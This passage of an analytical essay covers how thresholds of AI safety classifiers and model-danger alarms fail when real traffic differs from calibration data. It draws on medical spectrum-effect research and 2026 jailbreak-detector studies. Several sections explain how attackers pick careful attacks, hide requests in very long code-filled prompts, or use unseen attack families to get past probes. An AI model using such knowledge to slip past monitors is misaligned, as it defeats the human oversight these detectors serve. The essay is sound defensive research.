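Whole-model alarms are closer to the golf example, because a model's abilities determine both whether it is dangerous and how it scores. As developers build more capable models, more of them are dangerous, and those that aren't tend to be closer to being dangerous than earlier ones were. An FPR estimated from older, weaker models would therefore probably be too low for the next generation.

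The ROC curve is still useful when the base rate is unknown. A developer can collect threats and harmless cases separately and use the curve to compare detectors across every plausible base rate, as Fawcett and Flach recommend. But the comparison depends on each collection containing the right kinds of cases.

### Clear-cut cases flatter a test

Doctors call this kind of change the *spectrum effect*, which Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) define in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* as variation in a test's performance between settings or groups of patients. It arises because many diseases are matters of degree and every test has some error. Someone whose true blood sugar is just above the limit for diabetes can easily test below it, whereas someone far above the limit almost never will. The error rates therefore depend on how many people are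 near the limit.

Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this by giving each person a true value and a noisy measurement of it, with disease defined as a true value above a fixed limit. In one simulation, they made the disease rarer by lowering everyone's average. The detection rate fell because a larger share of the remaining patients were only just ill, and the false-positive rate fell too. In another, the population's true values had two separate peaks, which can happen when researchers recruit patients from a hospital and healthy people from elsewhere. When 20% of people were ill, the test detected 85% of them in the first simulation and 98% in the second.

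They also gave a hypothetical example of a doctor using a test for bacterial infection. The test has a detection rate of 97% and an FPR of 3% in a study that compares patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, the figures are 72% and 8%. If 10% of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time based on the study's figures, but 50% of the time based on those for the general population.

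*Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* (Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect with real blood samples. Early in the pandemic, manufacturers had validated antibody tests largely on samples from before the outbreak and from people with symptoms, some of whom had been in hospital. Einhauser and colleagues instead used 856 people from a random sample of a German district, weighted to represent the 4,185 people in the full study. They judged the tests against a separate laboratory measurement of whether each person's blood neutralised the virus. They then removed the 241 people with intermediate readings and recalculated the detection rates.

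| Antibody test | Detection rate, everyone | Detection rate, clear-cut cases only | Rate from original validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| In-house ELISA (IgG) | 89.2% | 98.2% | 96% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Roche, spike | 97.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Removing the intermediate cases brought the detection rates close to those in the original validations. The false-positive rates changed by at most about a quarter of a percentage point. The clear-cut group was artificial, but Einhauser and colleagues fixed the exclusion rule in advance and ran the analysis only once, so they did not pick the rule that gave the most striking result.

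The evidence across many studies is consistent with this but less precise. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* covered 487 test evaluations and found the highest accuracy in those that compared severe cases with healthy people. The odds ratio that summarises accuracy was 4.9 times as high in those evaluations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, which includes no effect. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about one in three of which found that the detection rate or the FPR was significantly associated with how common the disease was.

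The problem also arises in policing. Police forces train officers to judge whether a driver is under the influence of drugs, and *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* criticises the research behind the method. In a laboratory study, officers were worse at recognising people who had taken lower doses, but the headline accuracy figure came from tests at three and six times the usual prescription. A field study included only drivers whom other officers had already arrested as impaired and whose impairment was apparent in a second brief check.

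Safety researchers can make both mistakes. A red team (people who attack a system to test it) may write obvious attacks, and the harmless prompts may come from a dataset of homework questions and recipes. Anthropic tested its nuclear classifier on synthetic prompts, which may show the NNSA's warning signs more plainly than real conversations would. If so, the 94.8% detection rate overstates how well the classifier would do in real use. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, a study of tissue tests for a stomach bacterium, notes that false positives depend on which other conditions the people without the disease have. For a nuclear filter, the equivalents would include borderline but harmless material such as nuclear engineering courses and arms-control journalism.

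For whole-model alarms, the first dangerous model is likely to be only just above the dangerous level, because capability usually grows in steps. If the alarm is set exactly at that level and test errors follow a bell curve, the test has a 50% chance of missing a model at that level, a 16% chance of missing one that is one standard error above it, and a 2% chance of missing one that is two standard errors above it. A test that easily identifies models far above the dangerous level may therefore have close to a 50% chance of missing the first dangerous one.

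Error rates can change without changing the probability that an alarm is real. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, reserve the term *spectrum bias* for variation that also changes the likelihood ratio of a result, and hence the probability of disease after the test. If one group of users has twice the false positive rate and twice the detection rate of another, an alarm is equally likely to be real in both groups at the same base rate, though a larger share of threats goes undetected in the second group.

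### How far the error rates can move

A developer who can limit the difference between the proxy and real use can also limit the change in the error rates. One such limit uses the *total variation distance*. Take any set of possible cases and compare the share of the proxy's harmless cases in that set with the share of real harmless cases in it. The total variation distance D is the largest difference that any set can produce. The cases that set off the alarm are one such set, so

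|FPR in real use − FPR on the proxy| ≤ D

In the invented example, harmless scores follow bell curves with means 0 and 0.5, and D is 0.20. A developer who knew only D would have to allow for an FPR of up to 21%, while the real figure is 3.4%, up 2.4 percentage points. The bound is loose because it covers every threshold, including ones nobody would use for an alarm. The worst is 0.25, halfway between the two means, where the FPR would rise from 40% to 60%.

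The same bound is nearly exact for threats. When the mean threat score falls from 3 to 2, the distance between the two bell curves is 0.383, and the detection rate falls by 0.378. These numbers are close because the alarm threshold, 2.33, is near 2.5, where the shift lowers detection the most. When few false alarms are allowed, the threshold is far out in the tail of the harmless scores but often in the middle of the threat scores, so a shift of a given size can lower the detection rate much more than it raises the FPR.

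It helps to measure the distance between test cases and real threats using their scores. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), which studies how calibrated predictions fare when new data differ from old, stresses that its bound depends on the differences between prediction errors, not between the raw data. English and Portuguese prompts share almost no text, so the distance between their texts is close to 1, but a good filter may give both the same range of scores.

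Even when computed on scores, total variation counts differences that do not affect an alarm. If one system records scores in full and another rounds them to two decimal places, the distance is again 1, yet the shares above any threshold hardly differ. The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance* avoids this by comparing only the shares above each threshold. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example in which the Kolmogorov-Smirnov bound can support a 90% guarantee and the total variation bound cannot. In the invented example, though, the two distances are equal, because the set of scores with the largest difference is "every score above 0.25".

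Both distances are hard to establish. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate the total variation distance without knowing the two distributions' densities, and *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) notes that a small sample from deployment cannot certify a limit on it without further assumptions. By the standard formula, it takes about 1.8 million real harmless cases to estimate the share above each threshold, for all possible thresholds at once, to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence. If the true FPR is around 0.1%, counting false alarms at the one threshold in use gives similar precision with about 10,000 cases, so a developer who has that much harmless traffic should count them directly.

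*Two Conformal Constructions* also warns against adding D to the budget and treating the sum as a ceiling on a particular threshold's FPR. If the calibration procedure keeps the FPR within budget only on average, the sum also limits it only on average.

The other limit uses a ratio. Suppose no kind of harmless case is more than B times as common in real use as on the proxy. Adding up the cases that set off the alarm then gives

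FPR in real use ≤ B × FPR on the proxy

The ratio bound suits tight budgets, because the increase it allows shrinks with the FPR. In the example where network testers' share of harmless conversations grew from one in 200 to one in 50, B is 4 and D is at most 0.015. With a budget of 1%, the ratio bound limits the new FPR to 4% and the distance bound limits it to 2.5%, which is almost exactly right. With a budget of 0.1%, the limits are 0.4% from the ratio bound and 1.6% from the distance bound.

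The ratio bound fails if real use includes a kind of case that the proxy lacks, because B is then infinite. It also fails in the invented example, where a harmless case with score s is e^(0.5s − 0.125) times as common in real use as on the proxy. This ratio is 2.8 at the threshold and 6.5 at a score of 4, and it grows without limit as the score rises. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) deals with ratios like this. The equivalent bound for threats applies to the miss rate and is often useless. For example, if the miss rate on the proxy is 25% and B is 4, the bound allows a miss rate of 100% in real use.

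A third way to reason about a shift is to count the cases close to the threshold, which requires neither a distance nor a ratio. In the analysis in *Steer-to-Detect*, both error rates depend on the size of the shift and the share of cases near the threshold. If no harmless score rises by more than 0.5, the only new false alarms come from cases that used to score between 1.83 and 2.33. In the invented example, 2.4% of harmless cases fall in this range, which accounts for the whole increase in false alarms. About 38% of threats score within 1 point above the threshold, and the alarm misses all of them when threat scores fall by 1. A developer can count the cases in such a band using only proxy data, but must still guess how far scores might move to choose the band's width.

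All these calculations need some outside knowledge of how real cases differ from the proxy. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about predicting a classifier's accuracy on new data. Without assumptions about how the new data differ from the old, nobody can guarantee that estimates calibrated on the old data will still be right.

### Rankings often carry over when thresholds don't

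Changed cases are less of a problem for a developer who only wants to know which of several classifiers is best. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2024) reviews experiments in which researchers rebuilt popular test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models performed significantly worse on the new versions of two image-recognition sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But their error rates on the old and new versions were strongly correlated, so models that did better on one generally did better on the other. LeJeune and colleagues found a similar pattern for programs that locate objects in photographs. All of them did worse on a second collection of photographs, roughly in line with their errors on the first.

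They also proved that this should happen under certain conditions. Their main result concerns fairly simple models trained on normally distributed data with very many features. The mix of inputs may change, but the rule that connects an input to the right answer must stay the same. Under further assumptions about the shift, a change in training that reduces the error on one distribution also reduces it on the other. In a simpler version of the problem, it is enough for the training data to vary in every direction that matters to the answer. A filter trained only on attacks in plain text would not meet that condition if real attackers hid their requests in code.

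LeJeune and colleagues cite exceptions, in which models with similar results on the original distribution performed differently on another. In their own theory and experiments, different classes of model follow different curves, so a comparison between two versions of a probe is safer than one between a probe and a large text classifier. The experiments also measured overall error, so they are weak evidence about which detector catches the most threats at an FPR of 0.1%, where a few unusual harmless cases can decide the result.

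A fixed threshold can give different false positive and detection rates even when the ranking of cases is unchanged. Suppose every score in the invented example, harmless or threatening, rises by 0.5. Each threat still outranks the same harmless cases, so the ROC curve and the AUROC of 0.98 are unchanged. But the fixed threshold of 2.33 now gives an FPR of 3.4% and a detection rate of 88%, which is a different point on the curve from the one the developer chose.

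A ranking of detectors has the same limitation. Suppose a second detector gives threats a mean score of 2.5, so it catches 57% of them on the proxy while the first catches 75%. If harmless scores then rise by 0.5 and threat scores fall by 1 for both, the first detector catches 37% of threats and the second 20%, each with an FPR of 3.4%. The first detector is still the better choice, but both catch fewer threats and raise more false alarms than they did on the proxy. Similarly, a test for whole-model alarms may correctly rank models by how dangerous they are without indicating which score corresponds to danger.

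### When an attacker chooses the cases

The changes described so far could all have happened without anyone aiming at the threshold. News events, new customers and new products change harmless traffic, and past changes give some idea of how large the next one might be. Attackers, however, look for cases that score below the threshold, so their past behaviour is a poor guide once they have a reason to change it. Such deliberate changes are comparable to the exception in Fawcett and Flach's infection example, which holds "barring a mutation of the organism".

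An attacker also has no reason to keep the proxy's mix of crude and careful attacks. In the earlier example, the alarm caught 90% of crude attacks and 15% of careful ones. Attackers who discover the difference will use careful attacks, and the detection rate will fall to 15%, whatever average the developer measured. They may not need to know anything about the alarm to find an attack that evades it. If each attempt has an independent 75% chance of detection, there is a 94% chance that at least one of ten attempts will go undetected. The attacker can then reuse and share the prompt that worked.

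Researchers have extended some of the theory to people who change their behavior in response to a classifier. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) bounds the detection rate when the mix of inputs changes by a limited amount, and one of its examples is a shift caused by strategic responses. But the bound assumes that an input with given features is as likely as before to belong to the positive class. A disguised attack breaks that assumption by giving a threat the features of a harmless request. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) studies predictions for people who alter their inputs, and part of its analysis assumes that repeated alterations converge. This seems plausible for loan applicants who learn what a bank rewards, but less so for attackers who face a filter that its developer keeps updating.

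The two error rates therefore need different treatment. Most harmless users aren't trying to set off an alarm, so past traffic and the bounds above can help predict future false alarms. For detection, the developer needs the rate on the hardest attack that a capable attacker could find, and red-teaming can only give an upper limit on that rate. If the alarm catches 40% of attempts using the most successful attack the testers tried, there may be another attack that it catches less often.

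## Which thresholds carried over in tests of safety classifiers

The last section used invented shifts because their effects are easy to calculate. In six studies from 2026, researchers measured the effects of real shifts by applying a fixed threshold to cases that differed from those used to train or calibrate the classifier. Five studies tested detectors of harmful prompts or images, and the sixth tested software that flags errors in medical summaries. Most thresholds missed their intended error rates, some by more than a factor of ten, but a few met them.

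### Harmless cases from another source

In the most direct test, Tehabsim and colleagues paired five detectors with four open language models, giving 20 combinations. Four of the detectors read the model's internal signals, and the fifth measures only how unpredictable a prompt's wording is. For each combination, they set the threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions. They then applied that threshold to 500 harmless prompts from each of two collections of real users' messages, ToxicChat and WildChat.

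The most closely studied detector, MTK, compares a prompt with a bank of 1,600 harmless and malicious examples. On further Dolly prompts, its false positive rate (FPR) with Llama-2 stayed close to 5%, but on ToxicChat it ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model. The other detectors had similar problems, and 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model exceeded the FPR limit on WildChat. The exception, HiddenDetect with Mistral, flagged only 1.6% of WildChat prompts, but at that threshold it caught fewer than 4% of attacks.

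With only 200 calibration prompts, chance explains some of the overruns. One of the 19 was only 5.2%, or 26 flagged prompts against a limit of 25. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that a threshold set on so few prompts could produce a measured rate of up to about 9% by chance. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 combinations exceeded that. When they calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, its FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the size of the calibration set does not explain the gap. Disguised attacks among the supposedly harmless messages don't explain it either, since removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak changed the results little.

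Part of the cause was probably that MTK and the linear probe had used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. New Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' messages, which pulled the threshold down. A check on held-out Dolly prompts can't reveal this problem, because those prompts resemble the examples just as closely. But the detector that measures unpredictable wording uses no reference examples, and it still flagged 12% to 17% of ToxicChat prompts.

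Dolly was also unusually easy in a separate study. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, leaving out one dataset each time and testing on it. With the probe on Llama-3.1-8B and a threshold of 0.5, three entirely harmless datasets had FPRs of 0.4% (Dolly), 2.0% (a second collection of instructions) and 17.4% (emails from the energy company Enron). A developer who calibrates on Dolly will probably set a threshold that is too low for most other traffic.

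Fomin also looked for the best threshold on each dataset, and the results ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. That range overstates how much the probes' scores shifted between datasets, because "best" means the highest F1, which depends on the share of attacks in the dataset. In BIPIA, one of the two datasets with a best threshold of 0.01, 95% of the prompts are attacks, so flagging nearly everything produces a good F1. The other, deepset, is only 37% attacks, so that share can't be the whole explanation, though deepset has just 546 prompts. Using 0.5 everywhere lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA and 8 on deepset, but by less than one point on the dataset whose best threshold was 0.73. The false-positive rates at a single threshold are cleaner evidence, although they also come from slightly different probes, because each test required a new one.

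Sampling error is a much smaller concern in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*. Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, whether an input was safe, and used the probability of the answer "unsafe" as the score. They set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 8,109 images from the UnsafeBench benchmark, about 4,800 of them harmless. On new UnsafeBench images, the average FPR across the seven models was 5.4% to 6.0%, depending on how they chose or combined the prompts. On HoliSafe-Bench, where the classifier has to judge an image and a question together, the average was 16.2% to 17.4%.

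With each model's score averaged over 15 wordings of the question, Weng and colleagues found that detection also rose, from 29.7% on UnsafeBench to 40.7% on HoliSafe-Bench, as would be expected if scores rose for both harmless and unsafe inputs. But false alarms rose proportionally more. An unsafe input was about five times as likely as a harmless one to set off the alarm on UnsafeBench, and only 2.3 times as likely on HoliSafe-Bench.

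Correcting the scores to make them better probabilities, so that inputs with a score of 0.7 are unsafe about 70% of the time, did not prevent this. Weng and colleagues fitted such a correction on UnsafeBench, and it improved the probabilities on HoliSafe-Bench. But the FPR there was still 17.4% for the averaged score, the same as without the correction, and 19.5% for the best single prompt. Corrections of this kind stretch or compress the scale without changing the order of the inputs. A threshold for a 5% budget moves with the scale, so the alarm flags almost exactly the same inputs as before.

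A threshold for this type of classifier also depends on the wording of its instructions. Across the 15 wordings, which all asked for the same judgement, the standard deviation of an input's score averaged between 0.16 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who edits the instructions should therefore set the threshold again, even if the traffic hasn't changed.

The widest range of false-positive rates comes from Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. They trained linear probes to recognise requests that are unsafe in the situation a photograph shows, such as asking how to serve food that has visibly spoiled. They set each threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on one benchmark, VSCBench or MSSBench, and then applied it to the other. They did this for four layers in each of two vision-language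 models, which gave eight transfers in each direction.

| Thresholds set for a 5% FPR | FPR on new cases from the same source | FPR on cases from another source |
|---|---|---|
| Tehabsim and colleagues, MTK, Dolly to ToxicChat | About 5% | 11.6% to 27.2% |
| Weng and colleagues, UnsafeBench to HoliSafe-Bench | 5.4% to 6.0% | 16.2% to 17.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, VSCBench to MSSBench | 2.4% to 3.0% | 1.7% to 13.6% |
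| Zhang and colleagues, MSSBench to VSCBench | 2.2% to 6.7% | 55.0% to 79.5% |

One successful transfer is weak evidence that a threshold will hold on a third source. A developer who tested only the transfer from VSCBench to MSSBench might have judged the threshold tolerable, but when transferred from MSSBench to VSCBench, the same kind of probe flagged more than half of all harmless cases.

In all three studies, the FPR stayed reasonably close to 5% when the new harmless cases came from the same source as the calibration set. Tehabsim and colleagues also found that thresholds carried over more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though the match was not exact. ToxicChat and WildChat both contain real messages to chatbots, including typos, fragments and odd requests. Similarity of this kind seems to have mattered more than the number of calibration cases, since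 Weng and colleagues had thousands and still exceeded their FPR limit threefold.

### What remains after resetting the threshold

A developer who has harmless cases from the new source can use them to reset the threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues did this with about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, MTK's false positive rate on new ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%. But the higher thresholds let more attacks through. Averaged over twelve families of published jailbreaks, a linear probe on Llama-2 caught 95% of attacks at the Dolly threshold and 71% after the reset. The detection rate of GradSafe, another detector, fell from 75% to 35% on Mistral.

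At the threshold that caught 95% of attacks, the probe on Llama-2 flagged about 20% of ToxicChat prompts. On Dolly, the probe had appeared to offer 95% detection at a 5% false positive rate, but it could not achieve both on real users' messages.

The averages also hid large differences between families. With MTK on Llama-2, detection of one family rose from 11% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. The test contained 500 harmless prompts, so this increase in FPR meant flagging only 11 more of them.

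This can happen even when AUROC is high. The family's AUROC was 0.94, and two bell curves with that AUROC would give a detection rate of about 73% at an FPR of 5.4%. The real scores must instead have been bunched just below the threshold. The family's original prompts were all variations on a single request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 more from different requests. MTK again caught only 11%.

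A threshold set for a 5% FPR on 1,000 prompts can easily have a true FPR anywhere from about 3.7% to 6.4%. That range is wider than the difference between 5.4% and 7.6%, so luck in the calibration sample could determine whether a filter catches a tenth of such a family or all of it. But luck can't explain every gap. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.2% of the same family despite an AUROC of 0.92, and the bootstrap results suggest that this miss is stable.

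Detectors caught fewer attacks under tighter false-positive budgets. At a 1% budget, none of the detectors that read internal signals caught more than 42% of attacks on average, although average AUROC was as high as 0.96. Fomin found a similarly steep trade-off for attacks that hijack agents through their tools, with detection of 24% at an FPR of 0.4% and 88% at 3.0%. Developers choosing between budgets of this size should check detection for each attack family, because the average can change slowly while one family goes from caught to missed.

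Resetting the threshold helped least in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. It brought the false positive rate to between 4.2% and 5.1% in all 16 transfers, but this was almost guaranteed because they measured the rate on the same harmless cases they had used for the reset. Average detection was then between 6% and 14%, compared with the 5% that flagging cases at random would have caught. Even when they chose the threshold using the correct labels of the test cases, which no operator would have, detection did not exceed 15%.

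The probes ranked cases poorly after transfer, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.67, at worst no better than guessing. The classifiers in the last section kept their ranking accuracy when the test set changed, but their new test sets were close copies of the originals. Here the probes seem to have learned something specific to each benchmark. In MSSBench, each of the 578 photographs keeps the same label whatever the user asks about it, so a probe can do well by recognising dangerous-looking pictures and ignoring the request, which was of little use on the other benchmark.

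Probes trained on the same benchmark they were tested on did better. They caught up to 89% of unsafe cases when the test reused photographs from the training data, but only 30% to 41% when all the photographs were new. Under one way of splitting MSSBench, 58.5% of the records reused training photographs. A developer who relied on the 89% figure would have greatly overestimated the detection rate, even for new photographs from the same benchmark.

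The false-positive rate (FPR) can therefore jump after a transfer either because the scores shifted while the ranking stayed good, or because the ranking collapsed. If the ranking is still good, a developer can recover a useful alarm by moving the threshold, though its detection rate will be lower than it was on the proxy. If the ranking has collapsed, moving the threshold only reduces how often the alarm goes off. The developer can't distinguish the two using harmless cases alone, since resetting the threshold brings the FPR back to 5% either way.

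### Inputs much longer than the calibration set

Kramár and colleagues deliberately used different kinds of data to choose the threshold and to test it. They chose each threshold by minimising a weighted error, with a weight of 50 on false alarms for ordinary prompts, 5 on missed attacks and 2 on false alarms for harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily because attacks are very rare in real traffic, and they considered an occasional false alarm on a security question acceptable.

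The researchers chose the threshold using only short prompts, none of which were harmless security questions, so the weight of 2 had no effect at that stage. The threshold balanced false alarms on ordinary prompts unrelated to coding against missed short attacks, with one percentage point of false alarms counting as much as ten points of missed attacks. In testing, the ordinary short prompts were all about coding. The tests also included prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), which the researchers made by surrounding a request with large amounts of computer code.

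| Probe | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averages over the whole prompt | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Uses the highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Uses the highest-scoring ten-token stretch | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

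The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages its score over every token. A harmful request of 100 tokens among 900,000 makes up about one nine-thousandth of the average, so an attack in a long prompt scores close to the harmless code around it. The false-alarm rate did not reveal this problem, because it was even lower on long prompts than on short ones.

The second probe uses only the tokens with the highest scores. This keeps a short request from being diluted, but a longer prompt has more tokens that might score highly by accident. By the earlier arithmetic for repeated checks, if a short prompt has a 1.12% chance of a false alarm, a long prompt would need about 150 independent chances of that size to reach 82%. Real prompts don't divide neatly into independent chances, but a prompt with 900,000 tokens has many that could score highly by accident.

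The third probe takes weighted averages within short stretches of text and reports the highest, so a single odd token matters less and a short request still stands out. Kramár and colleagues trained it only on short prompts, and its threshold still carried over to long ones. The fourth probe achieved similar results after training on long prompts, but this made training 22 times as expensive. A threshold can therefore carry over despite a very large change in text length if the developer anticipates the change when designing the score.

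The short calibration data explains only part of the success, since the researchers knew that long prompts were a problem and chose which probe to take forward after seeing the test results. The long prompts were also synthetic, and real ones may hide requests in other kinds of text. The published rates have no error bars, and Kramár and colleagues describe the uncertainty in their overall comparisons as wide. These limitations don't cast much doubt on the rise in miss rate from 14% to 99%, but small differences between the better probes may mean little.

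The lesson probably applies to other features that change how a score adds up, such as the number of turns in a conversation. The linear probe missed 63% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 14% of short ones. The probe with ten-token stretches missed 26% of the multi-turn attacks, so the design that solved the length problem only partly solved this one.

### Attack families missing from the training data

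A threshold can keep its false positive rate but lose most of its detection rate when the attacks are new to the classifier. The usual test can't show this because it trains and tests the classifier on different prompts from the same datasets. Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in this kind of test. When he left one whole dataset out of training at a time, the AUROC over all the held-out prompts was 0.912.

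The difference suggests that the probe had partly learned to recognise datasets. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so recognising which of these a prompt came from is enough to classify it. In a separate check, a classifier using the same model's activations correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources, and none came close to removing the difference.

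At the fixed threshold of 0.5, the probe's detection rate varied widely between the held-out attack datasets. It caught 98.9% of attacks in one dataset of tool hijackings, but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, a collection of openly harmful requests. Yet it caught 90.8% of the prompts in AdvBench, which is also a collection of harmful requests. A developer who had tested only on AdvBench would have expected the probe to miss about 9% of attacks, but it missed 57% of those in HarmBench.

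Detection across these two datasets fell from 71% when each was left out alone to 45% when both were left out at once, because the probe could no longer learn about one from the other. This suggests that a few examples from a related source can help even if they don't match the real threat closely. Detection also depended on the underlying model. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught almost all of the dataset of tool hijackings, but one on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of it.

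In tests, Google's probe with ten-token stretches missed 2.4% of a set of known jailbreaks but 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten automatically. Kramár and colleagues had trained it on neither set, so a good result on one unfamiliar kind of attack did not predict the result on another.

Tehabsim and colleagues tried giving MTK examples of the family it had largely missed. They replaced 200 of the malicious examples in its reference bank with prompts built like those in the family, then reset the threshold to a 5% FPR. The table shows results averaged over three versions of each bank.

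| Language model | Detection of the target family, before and after | Average detection of the other eleven families, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.2% → 100% | 79% → 73% |
| Vicuna | 1% → 100% | 56% → 49% |
| Llama-2 | 4% → 71% | 61% → 56% |
| Mistral | 44% → 32% | 47% → 10% |

On three of the models, the new examples improved detection of the family they represented but lowered it somewhat for other families. On Mistral, detection fell for both. As a control, the researchers replaced the same number of examples with ordinary malicious prompts, which did not improve detection of the missed family on any model. The particular examples therefore caused the improvement, but a developer can't assume that adding one family won't reduce detection of the others. Detection rates for every family need to be rechecked after each such change, even if the new threshold keeps the FPR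 at 5%.

A determined attacker would probably be detected less often than these rates. Tehabsim and colleagues used published attacks and assumed that nobody had adapted them to the detector, and Fomin warns that his method does not measure resistance to adaptive attackers. A missed attack in these tests would also not necessarily have caused harm, because Tehabsim and colleagues measured how many attack prompts a detector flagged, whether or not the prompts worked. When they manually checked 40 responses that an automatic judge had called harmful, only 3 gave help that met a stricter standard of real harm.

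### Limits set with room to spare

The clearest example of thresholds that stayed within their limits comes from medicine. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks a language model's summaries of medical documents. It flags sentences in the summary that the source doesn't seem to support and highlights important sentences in the source that the summary seems to leave out. A clinician then reviews the marked sentences.

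Bedi and colleagues set two limits, both 15%, on misses instead of false alarms. On average, no more than 15% of documents should contain an unsupported sentence that the software fails to flag. The software should also overlook no more than 15% of the omissions in a document, averaged over documents, and the researchers wanted 95% confidence that the threshold met this second limit. They calibrated on documents from five collections, including hospital notes, X-ray reports and biomedical articles, and repeated the test with 100 random splits of each.

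On new documents from the same collections, the average rates were 5.7% to 12.8% for unsupported sentences and 2.0% to 10.4% for omissions. The omission thresholds had more margin because the 95% guarantee has to allow for an unlucky draw in a small calibration set. That margin can also absorb a modest change in the cases.

The thresholds were based on labels from GPT-5, an OpenAI model. To test them, Bedi and colleagues asked two clinicians to label 46 documents independently, then recalculated the error rates using the clinicians' labels and the same thresholds. For summaries of hospital stays, the share of omissions the software missed rose from 7.6% to 9.9% by one clinician's labels and 9.7% by the other's, both well below 15%. For summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, it rose from 3.3% to 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's.

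Three of these four results stayed within the limit, but each is based on 15 or 16 documents, most of which the researchers had also used for calibration. The fourth shows that slack doesn't help much when people disagree about what counts as an error. The two clinicians agreed less often about which omissions mattered in the conversations than in the hospital stays, so no single threshold could be expected to satisfy both.

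The limit on unsupported sentences had less margin and was easier to exceed. Bedi and colleagues added artificial mistakes to the calibration labels, including mistakes that matched the scoring model's own. This raised the rate of unsupported sentences from about 12% to between 16% and 17% in two collections, and from about 13% to 27% in a third. They also report that thresholds carried over less reliably to documents of other kinds or lengths, and they recommend recalibrating on local examples in any new setting. The medical results therefore support leaving a margin for small changes, but give little reason to skip recalibration after a large one.

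Slack also increases the amount of text the software highlights. In the three collections with the longest documents, it highlighted between 62% and 72% of the source sentences, leaving the clinician most of the document to read. Much of this is because the score separates omissions from other sentences poorly, but the guarantee also contributed. Depending on the collection, the software highlighted between 1.08 and 2.51 times as much text as it did with thresholds chosen for efficiency without any guarantee.

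Keeping false alarms under a limit means missing more threats. In the invented example, a developer who wants the FPR to stay at 1% even if harmless scores rise by 0.5 has to set the threshold at 2.83 from the start. On the proxy, this lowers the FPR to about 0.2% and detection from 75% to 57%. Detection is lower even if the scores never rise.

The changes in the other studies were mostly too large for this approach. No reasonable amount of slack would have covered the rise from 5% to nearly 80% that Zhang and colleagues observed. MTK's worst overrun on ToxicChat was 5.4 times the budget. Even if that multiple had stayed the same at stricter thresholds, Tehabsim and colleagues would have had to aim for about 0.9% on Dolly to stay within 5% on ToxicChat. The multiple would probably have grown, as it did in the invented example. By the formula for calibration sets, guaranteeing 0.9% with 95%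 confidence takes more than 300 harmless prompts, but the Dolly calibration set had 200.

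## Correcting a threshold for a known or suspected mismatch

Once an alarm is in use, its operator starts to learn how real cases differ from the proxy test cases. Almost every operator has plenty of unlabelled traffic. Some also know how common threats are or how the mix of users has changed, but few know what the next attack will look like. Which corrections are possible depends on what the operator knows, and they are much better at reducing false alarms than missed threats.

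### Resetting the threshold on real traffic

The simplest correction needs only unlabelled traffic. The operator scores a recent random sample of conversations and moves the threshold so that the intended share scores above it. To flag 1% of traffic, for example, the operator would set the threshold so that 100 conversations in a sample of 10,000 score above it. Because of sampling error, the true share of traffic flagged will usually be between 0.8% and 1.2%.

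This treats every conversation in the sample as harmless, which is nearly true when threats are rare. In the invented example, one conversation in 10,000 is a threat, so a million conversations contain 100 threats. If the operator sets the threshold to allow 10,000 alarms, about 75 of them are threats and about 9,925 are false, so the FPR is 0.993% instead of 1%. If the operator allows only 1,000 alarms, or 0.1%, about 46 of them are threats, and the error is still small.

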